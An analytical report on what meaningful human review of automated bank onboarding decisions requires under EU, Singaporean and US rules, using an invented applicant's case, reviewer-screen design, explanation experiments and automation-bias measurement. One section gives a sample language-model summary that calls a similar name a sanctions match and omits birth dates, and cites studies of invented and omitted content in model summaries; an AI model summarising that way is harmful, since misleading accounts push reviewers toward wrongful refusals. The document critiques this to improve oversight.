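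The wording still favours the strict reading. Article 76(5) refers to "any decision" and to the accuracy of "such a decision", in the singular. Where the legislators wanted people to supervise a process, they said so, as in Article 75 on information sharing, which requires "adequate human oversight" of "processes". If intervention on request were enough, the separate right to challenge a decision would add very little. People who have been wrongly accepted also have no reason to request intervention.

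Sampling is also poorly suited to the stated purpose. If one in 1,000 of the bank's automatic acceptances is wrong, the bank makes 90 such mistakes a year. A random 2% sample would contain 1,800 files and, on average, fewer than two of the mistakes, so even perfect reviewers would leave about 88 uncorrected. The sample gives the bank a rough estimate of its error rate, and a better-targeted sample would find more mistakes, but reviewing a sample does not ensure the accuracy of the decisions outside it.

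A bank could check every customer with a fairly small staff. At two minutes per file, 90,000 files take 3,000 hours, or about two full-time employees. At ten minutes per file, the work takes about ten employees. For an online bank, the delay is probably a bigger problem, since applicants expect an account within an hour, even late at night. The bank could open the account immediately and block transactions until a reviewer has looked at the file. The Regulation already allows a similar arrangement when a bank opens an account before it has finished verifying the customer's identity. However, a reviewer who spends two minutes on each file and finds one bad file in 1,000 may soon stop looking for it, which would make the intervention nominal.

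A bank could also get around both readings in practice. If the app repeatedly fails to match Haddadi's selfie, she may give up, and the bank may record an incomplete application rather than a refusal. For her, the effect seems the same. A bank that wanted to comply in substance would count such abandoned applications as decisions, or at least offer applicants help from a person before they leave.

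No official interpretation seems to have settled the question, so a bank preparing for July 2027 would be taking a real legal risk if it relied on sampling alone. Some critics want a much stricter rule. In its response to AMLA's draft guidelines on monitoring customers, the Dutch foundation Privacy First (2026) called for a ban on using automated means to detect crime, citing serious abuses in the Netherlands. Article 76(5) instead assumes that firms will use such software and regulates the decisions that follow.

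### AMLA's standards

AMLA's technical standards on customer due diligence are unlikely to define "meaningful human intervention". AMLA completed the final draft on 30 September 2026. It describes its mandate as covering the information that firms must collect, the sources they may use to verify identity, and the features that electronic identification must have. It also chose not to repeat provisions that are already detailed enough in the Regulation. AMLA could still issue guidance on human intervention separately.

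The European Commission now has the draft. AMLA proposes that the standards apply six months after they enter into force, so they would have to enter into force by 10 January 2027 to apply from the same day as the Regulation. The Commission still has to adopt them, and Parliament and the Council can object, so the Regulation will probably apply for a while without them. The National Law Review's *EU Anti-Money Laundering Authority Finalises Three Technical Standards on AML/CFT Requirements* advises firms to start preparing now.

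The standards matter more for identifying people remotely. Under Article 7 of the February 2026 consultation draft (Springlex, *Article 7 Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis*), firms were to use a recognised electronic identity where possible. They could check a passport or identity card remotely if no electronic identity was available or they could not reasonably expect the applicant to have one. The law firm HSF Kramer noted that firms would have to justify using this alternative, and the European Banking Federation objected to this requirement (EBF, 2026). According to *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR* (Liang, 2026), the final draft still puts electronic identity first and allows alternatives case by case, with a justification.

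An electronic identity can remove the reviewer from the identification step, because someone checked the holder's identity when the credential was issued and the bank only verifies the credential. Under Article 76(5), the bank would still need a person involved in the decision to accept the holder as a customer.

### What a person must do in a remote identity check

Since October 2023, firms in the EU have followed the European Banking Authority's guidelines on remote onboarding. The guidelines do not require a person for every check. A firm must write down which steps are fully automated and which need human intervention, test the system before using it, and keep monitoring it. If an image is too poor for a reliable check, the firm must stop the process and restart it, or send the applicant to a face-to-face check.

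In an unattended check, where the applicant deals only with software, the guidelines rely on liveness tests and strong matching algorithms. When an employee conducts the check by video, the employee must understand the relevant anti-money-laundering rules and know how people try to cheat such checks. The firm must also give the employee an interview guide with advice on spotting suspicious behaviour. Where possible, it should vary the order of the applicant's actions and assign employees at random, which makes it harder to rehearse a fraud or bribe the employee who will conduct the check.

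Some countries go further. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certifies remote identity-checking services under a standard called PVID. A certified service must record video of the applicant and their identity document, analyse it with software, and have a trained operator examine it. The software cannot approve an identity without the operator, even when the similarity score is high.

Spain's anti-money-laundering authority, Sepblac, authorised identification by live videoconference in 2016 and by recorded video in 2017. With recorded video, the applicant can complete the process alone at any hour, and a specially trained employee reviews the recording before the applicant can use the account. Requiring this review first is similar to the delayed activation that might help a bank comply with Article 76(5).

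Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, prescribes the human check in the most detail. Its 2017 circular on video identification requires a trained employee in access-restricted premises to speak to the applicant live. The employee asks the applicant to tilt the identity document to show its security features, checks several of them, compares the applicant's face with the photograph, and asks questions to test whether the answers are plausible. The applicant must also enter a one-time code during the call. The employee must stop the identification if the light, the picture or the answers leave doubts.

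| Rules | When a person acts | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| EBA guidelines, unattended check | Only where the firm's procedures call for it | Handles the cases that the firm sends to staff |
| EBA guidelines, live video | During the check | Follows an interview guide and looks for deception |
| France, PVID | After the recording, in every case | Examines the document and face alongside the software's results |
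| Spain, recorded video | Before the customer uses the account | Reviews the recording and verifies the identity |
| Germany, live video | Throughout the call | Tests the document, compares the face, asks questions, and stops if in doubt |

These checks establish only whether the applicant is the person named in the document. A German agent who has just spoken to Haddadi could confirm that she is Lina Haddadi despite her similarity score of 0.78. The agent would not normally see the sanctions alert or know why the software gave Haddadi a particular risk rating. However careful the video check, the bank could still refuse her automatically after she passed it, and the check would not count as human intervention in that refusal.

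### The AI Act and the credit score

The AI Act requires human oversight only for uses it classes as high-risk, which at onboarding mainly means credit scoring. Fraud detection is excluded. So is biometric verification used only to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, which means that comparing Haddadi's selfie with her passport is not a high-risk use. The Act does not list sanctions screening or money-laundering risk ratings as high-risk either.

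Some cases are borderline. A single model that combines repayment risk with fraud signals still assesses creditworthiness, so a lender could not safely treat it as fraud detection. Searching for an applicant's face in a database of past fraudsters does more than confirm her identity. But the Act's definition of remote biometric identification covers people identified without their active involvement, and an applicant who takes a selfie is plainly involved, even if she does not know about the search. A video tool that inferred her emotions to detect lying would be subject to separate rules on emotion recognition.

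Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The fraud-prevention vendor Meelo concludes that rubber-stamping does not meet this definition of oversight. That fairly describes the article's purpose, but Article 14 mainly governs how the system is built, so a provider could supply a very good override function that the bank's staff never use.

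Article 26 covers what the staff do. It applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. A bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. It can meet the monitoring duty by complying with existing financial rules on internal governance. Article 26 does not require the overseer to examine each credit application, so the looser model, in which people govern the system and handle exceptions, is easier to defend here than under Article 76(5).

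Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person significantly affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation. According to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025), the deployer must explain the role of the system in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. If the bank refused Haddadi's overdraft because of her score, it would have to tell her what part the score played in the decision. A reviewer who had only confirmed the refusal could add little to that explanation.

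The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. The anti-money-laundering rule on human intervention therefore applies almost five months before the AI Act's rules on human oversight.

### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, published its final guidelines on managing AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and every form of AI, so they cover screening software and risk ratings as well as credit scores. The guidelines are not legally binding, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when assessing it.

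Firms must apply controls over the life of an AI system, including human oversight, testing, monitoring and data governance, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. These controls should be proportionate to the risk. A bank that uses AI to proofread emails needs only basic policies, while The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that credit decisions call for closer scrutiny and stronger controls. MAS also expects firms to pay particular attention to AI that could unfairly deny people access to financial services. That would be relevant to Haddadi, who was refused even though her credit score was fine.

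The November 2025 consultation draft was more specific about reviewers. According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*, it called for human oversight to account for automation bias and decision fatigue, and to include documented interventions. Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management* describes the draft as complementing MAS's existing principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. The industry association ASIFMA supported the aims but asked for proportionate oversight rather than blanket requirements (ASIFMA, 2026). Requiring a person to approve every output would have been hard to reconcile with that request, and the final guidelines follow a risk-based approach.

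The expectations on governance and risk management, including an inventory of AI uses, apply to firms from 7 October 2027. Those on controls over the life of a system, and on the staff and technology needed to run it, apply from 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. (The Straits Times gives 8 October for the later date.) Human oversight is in the later group, so a Singaporean bank must know which onboarding systems use AI a year before it has to show that people oversee them properly.

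Firms remain accountable for third-party AI in the services they deliver. If a supplier will not let a bank test a screening model or see why it produced a match, the bank may have to limit its use of the model or replace it. MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on AI agents, which can carry out several onboarding steps before a person sees anything.

### The United States regulates reasons and models

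American banks must verify identity, explain many refusals and manage the risks of their models, but no general federal rule entitles an applicant to human review. Under the customer identification rule, a bank must have procedures for forming a reasonable belief that it knows each customer's true identity. It may use documents, databases or both. The procedures must also cover cases where the bank cannot form that belief, including when it should refuse to open an account. Software may do all of this if the bank's procedures are sound.

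In *The End of the Onboarding Snapshot*, Díaz Santos (2026) says that a proposal from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, would make customer due diligence more continuous, much like AMLA's standards. Díaz Santos was writing for ThetaRay, which sells software for continuous checks and so has an interest in this reading. If it is right, software would reassess customers more often after onboarding, and any decision about whether to involve a person would recur.

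For credit, the main safeguard is the adverse-action notice. A lender that refuses an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the completed application, and either give the specific principal reasons or tell her how to get them. If the refusal came from a scoring system, the reasons must relate to factors the system scored. "You did not reach our minimum score" is not specific enough. The reasons give the applicant something to correct or dispute, but she has no right to have a person reconsider the decision.

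When a lender or bank relies on a consumer report, such as a credit file or a record of past account problems, the notice must also name the agency that supplied the report and state that the agency did not make the decision. Under the SCHUFA judgment, by contrast, the supplier's score can itself be the decision. The applicant may obtain a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it, which the agency must then investigate.

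*TransUnion v. Ramirez* involved someone in Haddadi's position. In 2011 a car dealer ran a credit check on Sergio Ramirez and received an alert that he might be on the US government's sanctions list. The credit agency TransUnion had compared only first and last names, although comparing birth dates would have helped rule him out. The dealer refused to sell him the car. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts, and a jury found that TransUnion had failed to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose misleading reports had gone to other businesses, including Ramirez, could recover damages for this failure. The law addressed the quality of the match and the harm from sharing it, but did not require the dealer to have a person examine the alert before refusing the sale.

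The US Treasury's sanctions office publishes steps for checking a possible match, which include comparing the full sanctions entry with everything the firm knows about the customer. A bank has a strong reason to follow them, because it can be liable for a sanctions violation even if it did not know about the match. It has much less reason to avoid wrongful refusals, because it loses only one customer and the applicant suffers most of the harm.

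Human judgement has a more formal place in model-risk management. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance calling for "effective challenge" of models, meaning critical analysis by informed people who were independent enough to question a model and influential enough to get it changed. They examine a credit model's assumptions, data and errors, whereas a reviewer examines an applicant's file. Their role resembles the looser reading of Article 76(5), in which people are in charge of the rules. Their work can improve thousands of decisions at once, for example by getting birth dates added to a name-matching system. But a model that wrongly refuses one applicant in 200 might pass validation, and each applicant it wrongly refused would still need someone to review her case.

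## What a reviewer must know and be shown

The employee who reviews Lina Haddadi's case has to understand how the software generally works and fails, why it recommended refusing her, and what is true of her. Training can provide the general knowledge. The screen has to show the reasons for the recommendation, and the facts about Haddadi come from documents, lists and sometimes Haddadi herself.

### Three kinds of understanding

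A reviewer can have any one of these without the other two. An experienced analyst may know that name-screening software compares only spellings and that most of its alerts concern the wrong person. But if her screen shows only the word "refuse", she cannot tell whether a name, a photograph or a phone number caused the recommendation, so she does not know whether the software is wrong about Haddadi.

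A new colleague might see the full reason, a name similarity of 75 against a threshold of 70, and still misread it. If nobody has told him that the score ignores dates of birth, he may assume the software has already compared them. He may also read 75 as a 75% chance that Haddadi is the listed woman. In the earlier example of 100,000 applicants, only one alert in about 2,000 was real, so the chance is nearer 0.05% before any further evidence.

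Someone at the bank who used to work with Haddadi might know that she was born in 1991, which settles the sanctions alert. But they have no reason to mention her age unless they also know that the alert concerns a woman born in 1968.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects reviewers to understand the software in outline. Otherwise, it says in its consultation draft, they would have to redo the whole assessment to know how much weight the output deserves. It also asks whether reviewers know basic statistics, and suggests using a team where one person cannot master both the subject and the software. For example, a sanctions specialist might judge the match while a colleague explains the score.

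The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, recommends training reviewers on cases the system got wrong (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) adds that a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete.

Reviewers need this general knowledge even when the system explains individual outputs. According to the EDPS, explanations typically cover routine operation and may not reveal that a case lies outside what the system handles well. The paper cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. When the software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate.

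### Dutch advice on presenting the data

Software may use hundreds or thousands of data points, more than a reviewer can take in. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns in its draft that both too little and too much data lead to poor decisions, and lets each organisation choose what to show. A bank could put the few facts that drove the result on the main screen and let the reviewer open the rest.

Reviewers also need context for the numbers they see. The draft gives the example of a risk score of 0.5, which means little to someone who does not know what it is based on or how it compares with other scores. Likewise, a reviewer who sees Haddadi's face similarity of 0.78 needs to know that the threshold is 0.80, and it would help to know how often genuine customers with old passport pictures fall just below it.

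The order of information matters because people tend to judge later information against what they saw first, an effect called anchoring. A reviewer who first reads "potential fraudster" may read the rest of the file with that label in mind. Even an alphabetical list can distort the review. In the draft's example, people from Amsterdam may face further investigation more often than people from Zoetermeer.

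The draft also advises against showing a fraud score in red, since the colour can imply that the person has committed fraud, but it accepts that colours and pop-ups can prompt reviewers to check something. In Haddadi's case, the bank could highlight the conflict between the two birth dates and leave the recommendation in plain type.

Reviewers should also be able to correct the data. A misplaced comma can turn an ordinary amount into an enormous one, which software may flag as fraud but a person would recognise as a typing error. The draft suggests letting reviewers check, correct, add or request data on the screen. This is different from overriding the result, and a bank needs to allow both. After a correction, the software should recalculate its score, and the file should keep the original value so that others can see what went wrong.

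Some relevant facts will not be in the system, so the reviewer may have to ask the applicant for them. The draft notes that such questions can be a burden and that the GDPR's principle of data minimisation still applies. More information can also bring in the reviewer's own prejudices, so EDPS recommends masking sensitive data that the review does not strictly need. But the bank may not know in advance what a reviewer will need, so a sensible compromise would be to show her that a hidden item exists and let her open it after recording a reason.

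### The British experiment on explaining credit decisions

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has tested whether explanations help people notice wrong credit decisions. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, recruited 8,860 UK adults from an online panel and asked each to accept or challenge five credit card decisions made by an algorithm. Participants imagined they were the applicant, knew the algorithm could make mistakes, and earned money for correct answers.

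Of the five decisions, one acceptance and one refusal were correct. The other three were wrong refusals with planted errors. In one, the algorithm used a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In another, it relied entirely on debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000. In the last, it ignored relevant facts, including an income of £280,000. Participants could find the false debt account by comparing the explanation with the profile, but to challenge the other two refusals they had to judge that the algorithm's logic was poor.

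The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four types of explanation:

- All available data: every item the algorithm could have used, including those it ignored, with its source and the average for past applicants.
- Factors used: only the items the algorithm considered, with their importance and effect.
- Combination: the factors used, with their importance, effect, sources and averages.
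- Combination plus rule: the same, with the exact decision rule.

In one example from the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the algorithm's rule was to accept anyone with fewer than 0.5 debt collection accounts and fewer than 0.5 late payments in the previous 24 months, which means none of either.

The table shows the share of participants who judged each decision correctly. The "factors used" column is calculated from the differences Belton and colleagues reported, so it may be off by a point.

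| Decision | All available data | Factors used | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct refusal | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong refusal: incorrect input | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Wrong refusal: reliance on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Wrong refusal: relevant factor ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| All five | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |

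Listing all the available data made the incorrect input slightly harder to spot, but it helped people challenge faulty logic. The advantage was largest for the ignored income, which 51% of participants challenged when shown the full list and 31% when shown the decision rule. Belton and colleagues suggest that a wrong input stands out more in a shorter list. They also suspect that people who see the algorithm's logic check whether it followed that logic, and forget to ask whether the logic makes sense. The experiment was not designed to test either idea.

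Participants also misjudged their own ability. Of those who saw all the available data, 72% felt confident about challenging a wrong decision, compared with 76% to 78% in the other groups, which did worse.

The percentages do not apply to bank staff. Three of the five decisions in the experiment were wrong, whereas a reviewer may read hundreds of files before encountering an error. Staff also know more about lending than the public and have less reason to object to a refusal. The researchers counted a decision as wrong if it differed from their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment, but a real lender might reasonably refuse someone with recent debt collections despite a high income.

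The difference between the types of error should carry over. A reviewer can find a false input by careful comparison, but finding an ignored fact requires knowing that the software ignored it, which an explanation limited to the factors used does not show. Experienced staff may notice anyway, but the experiment with clinicians suggests that expertise does not fully protect people from being misled by a neat explanation. A bank would therefore do well to show reviewers important facts that the software did not use, labelled as unused. It should also test the screen on its own staff with planted errors, since asking them whether they find it helpful would mostly measure their confidence.

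### One case file, built twice

Suppose Haddadi's reviewer sees a red box with a combined risk score of 82, the word "refuse" and a large button to confirm. A small menu lets the reviewer send the case to someone else. Everything the reviewer would need in order to disagree is in other systems.

The bank could instead build the case file around the two checks that led to the recommendation. The dates and error rates below are invented, like the rest of the case.

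| | Sanctions alert | Face match |
|---|---|---|
| Score and threshold | Name similarity 75; threshold 70 | Face similarity 0.78; threshold 0.80 |
| What the software compared | The spellings "Lina Haddadi" and "Leena Hadadi" | The selfie and the passport picture |
| Evidence for a problem | The names are similar | The score is 0.02 too low |
| Evidence against | Haddadi was born in 1991 and the listed woman in 1968; their nationalities differ (the software used neither fact) | The passport is genuine, Haddadi passed the liveness test, and the picture is nine years old |
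| Sources and dates | Passport issued in 2017; sanctions list of 30 November 2026 | Picture from 2017; selfie of 1 December 2026 |
| Missing items | The listed woman's passport number and photograph | A comparison by a trained person; a recent photograph |
| Known error rate | 1,999 of the last 2,000 alerts were false | 6% of genuine customers with pictures this old score below 0.80 |
| Available actions | Close the alert with a reason; ask for more evidence; refer to the sanctions team | Ask for a new selfie or a second document; refer to a trained face examiner |

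Below the table, the file shows that the other checks raised no concerns and lists four possible outcomes: accept, accept without the overdraft, refuse, or keep the case open.

The reviewer can now tell whether Haddadi is the woman on the list. She almost certainly is not, because their birth dates are 23 years apart and their nationalities differ. Some sanctions entries give only an approximate date of birth, marked "circa", and a two-year difference from such a date would be much weaker evidence. The file should therefore reproduce the entry exactly.

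The reviewer still can't be certain that Haddadi is the person in the passport, but she can see that the score only just missed the threshold, that an old photograph is a plausible reason, and that nobody has yet compared the faces. She also knows whom to ask. The best decision is probably to close the sanctions alert, keep the application open and send the two pictures to a trained examiner. The evidence doesn't support refusing Haddadi or accepting her immediately, even though the red screen made refusal the easiest choice.

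The file also shows what would change the software's recommendation and how old each fact is. If the passport reader had misread Haddadi's year of birth, the reviewer could compare that field with the passport image and correct it.

A reviewer who reads that 1,999 of 2,000 alerts were false may close the next one without looking, even though it could be the real match. The error rate helps the reviewer judge how much a score means, but only the identifying details can settle a particular alert. The EDPS also recommends displaying confidence scores, which estimate how certain a result is. The bank should not present a name similarity of 75 as a confidence score.

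### Summaries written by language models

Assembling such a file takes time, and banks have begun to use language models for the work. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a working system for finding money mules, people who move criminals' money through their accounts. Analysts reported that the model's written summaries made alerts easier to assess and drew their attention to warning signs they might not normally monitor. These reports are evidence that the summaries were convenient, but they do not establish whether the summaries were accurate.

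A model might summarise Haddadi's case like this: "The applicant's name matches a sanctioned individual. Biometric verification failed. Recommend refusal." The summary describes a similar name as a match and a narrow miss as a failure. It also omits both birth dates, so a reviewer who read nothing else would have little reason to disagree.

Most measurements of such errors come from medicine. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences from model-written clinical notes. They found invented content at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at 3.45%, and considered 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect patient care. If 1.47% of sentences contained an invention and the errors were independent, about a quarter of 20-sentence summaries would contain at least one.

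In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments, mostly positive, on AI summaries of patient records. When they found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. One summary described a narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record called it "moderate". A model checking a customer might similarly report a possible match as a confirmed one.

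People also write poor summaries. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, blinded reviewers rated a model's one-line summaries above physicians' for accuracy and completeness. But in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, the AI summary had the higher average rating in only 25 of 70 cases. Newer models may well do better than those in these medical studies. A bank should compare a model's summary with what a busy analyst would have written.

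Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because they leave nothing in the summary to check. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns legal drafting, argues that the only way to find them is to redo the work. The argument is convincing for open-ended work such as searching for bad news about an applicant, where nobody knows in advance how many relevant articles exist. It is too pessimistic for the routine parts of onboarding. A bank knows that every sanctions alert needs two birth dates, for example, so a template can show that one is missing.

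Using more models as checkers helps only partly. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93, but the seven that every system missed were all omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that models also have trouble detecting omissions in clinical notes, and none of the five types of remedy it tested made detection reliable enough to use.

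Human reviewers do not seem to share this weakness, but they miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and they missed false statements and omissions at about the same rate. Because physicians are trained and are accountable for what they send, this result is more worrying for banks than a similar one from consumers would be.

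Links to sources help only if reviewers open them. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), even on ChatGPT, the chatbot with the highest rates, participants hovered over references only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. Most users were satisfied anyway. The research reviewed in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) suggests that people engage more with evidence shown in place, for example in a drop-down box, than with links to other pages. Checking sources also made people better at deciding when to rely on an answer, though they still sometimes relied on it too much. These were ordinary users with no duty to check anything, and there seem to be no comparable figures for compliance staff.

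The safest approach is to have ordinary software, not the model, supply the facts that decide the case. The software can copy names, birth dates and scores straight from the records and leave missing fields visibly empty. The model can summarise news articles and correspondence, with the original passage next to each statement and a list of the searches it ran. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) similarly recommends prioritised evidence, explicit unknowns, suggested next steps, and consistency checks on figures and dates.

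### What the customer may learn

The EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, concerns the explanation that a customer can demand. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it disclosed to her was at odds with its assessment, because it indicated very good credit.

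The Court of Justice held that people subject to solely automated decisions have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The explanation must be clear enough for them to understand which of their data the firm used and how. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not.

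If a firm objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in cases that involve trade secrets.

Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes how the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens proposes to apply these duties. Firms would explain the process in general terms before the decision and provide a personal explanation on request, starting with a short overview. Firms should avoid vague words such as "may" and "possibly". A firm that withholds information would have to tell the customer that the explanation is limited and why.

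Haddadi's bank could therefore tell her that her selfie did not match her passport picture closely enough, that her name resembles one on a sanctions list, and that the software would have recommended accepting her without these two results. That is enough for her to object, because she already knows when she was born and whose face is in the passport. The reviewer needs documents to check these facts. The reviewer also needs error rates and details of the fraud checks, which the bank may have good reason to keep from applicants. Knowing what would have changed the result does not tell the reviewer whether the data were correct or the threshold was sensible.

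CK's case suggests that a case file should also contain the score the firm actually used, recorded at the time, because the score she received did not fit the refusal. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not require firms to give customers all this, but a specialist would need something close to it to check the software.

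The ban on revealing suspicion reports and money-laundering analyses restricts disclosure further. The GDPR allows legislators to limit the right to an explanation when necessary and proportionate. They may also let a firm conceal the limit if mentioning it would defeat its purpose. A bank that has filed a report may therefore be unable to say that its explanation is incomplete, although the Dutch draft would normally require it to.

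If a bank explains every refusal except those involving a suspicion report, an applicant who receives no reasons can guess that there is one. The bank should therefore give whatever ordinary reasons it can truthfully disclose, such as a failed face match. It can also keep confidential items in a separate part of the case file, so that the employee or language model drafting the letter never sees them. The reviewer who decides the case may still need to see them, and must then be careful about what she asks the applicant. She can request a second identity document, since any applicant might have to send one, but a question about a particular payment could reveal that the bank is investigating it.

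## Automation bias and how it affects reviewers

Lina Haddadi's reviewer may have both birth dates on the screen and still confirm the refusal simply because the software recommended it. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or to miss what the machine did not flag. A reviewer who follows a wrong output, such as Haddadi's sanctions match, makes an error of commission. A reviewer who overlooks an altered date on a passport because the document check raised no alert makes an error of omission.

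If a firm sends its reviewers only proposed refusals, they will mostly make errors of commission, which hurt honest applicants. Errors of omission occur in the files the software has passed, and let in people the firm should have stopped. An error of commission can also let in an impostor, if the reviewer accepts a wrong "match" between a selfie and a stolen passport.

Text drafted by a language model can lead to both. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed most of the planted errors, but that alone does not prove automation bias, because they might have missed as many in a colleague's draft.

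### Other reasons to agree or disagree

A reviewer who agrees with a wrong output is not necessarily biased. If nothing in the file contradicted the output, even a careful reviewer would have agreed with it. Relying on software can also be sensible. Someone who judges 65% of face pairs correctly would make fewer mistakes by always following a system that is right 92% of the time. But a reviewer who always follows the system corrects none of its errors, and correcting them is the reason for having a reviewer.

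Reviewers can anchor on a person's decision as well as a machine's. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to rate the similarity of faces. Earlier verdicts swayed the ratings whether the researchers attributed those verdicts to a computer or a person. Some apparent trust in machines is therefore probably deference to any earlier verdict, and a bank that has one employee check another's decision may have the same problem.

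Fatigue also causes errors, even when reviewers use no software. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) cites laboratory studies in which people became considerably worse at spotting impostors over a long session. A tired reviewer should do worse on every case, including those without a recommendation. Automation bias makes reviewers err more often on cases with a wrong recommendation than on similar cases with none.

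The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when following it would lead to better decisions. The same reviewer can accept the software's mistakes and override its correct results, so frequent overrides do not prove good judgement.

### Measuring ability and leaning separately

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones from a general leaning towards agreement. Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and *F* the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides. Then:

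*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Ability is *d′*, which is zero for someone who overrides right and wrong outputs equally often. The leaning is *c*, and a positive value means that the reviewer tends to agree. (The formulas assume that the strength of the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, which is only roughly true in practice.)

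Suppose three reviewers each examine 100 wrong outputs and 100 right ones:

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Ability, *d′* | Leaning towards agreement, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 69 | 31 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Ben | 31 | 7 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Carla | 31 | 31 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Ben and Carla catch the same number of errors. Ben can tell correct decisions from incorrect ones about as well as Anna, but he needs much stronger evidence before he disagrees. Carla can't tell them apart, so she needs better evidence or more skill. Urging her to disagree more often would only add random overrides.

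Ben's tendency to agree with the software may be reasonable. If only 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, Anna catches about seven of them but overrides about 307 correct ones, while Ben catches three and overrides 69. Whether Ben agrees too often depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. To find out whether the software causes this tendency, the bank would have to compare his decisions with and without the output on the screen.

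### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The largest relevant test on finance professionals comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, and decided how much of a hypothetical 100-point loan to repay after it had grown to 300 points. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. The "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while the discriminatory version used both and favoured men and Germans.

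In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the two countries each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. They earned more if the applicant they chose did well, though the average bonus was only about €4 to €6. The researchers randomly assigned 474 to get advice from the fair version, 477 to get advice from the discriminatory version, and 460 to decide alone. Those with advice saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers also told them whether their version took gender and nationality into account.

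Accounts of the experiment differ on how much the professionals followed the advice. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that they "largely ignored AI advice". A conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, says they followed it in 55% of cases. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says only that people were as likely to follow the discriminatory version as the fair one.

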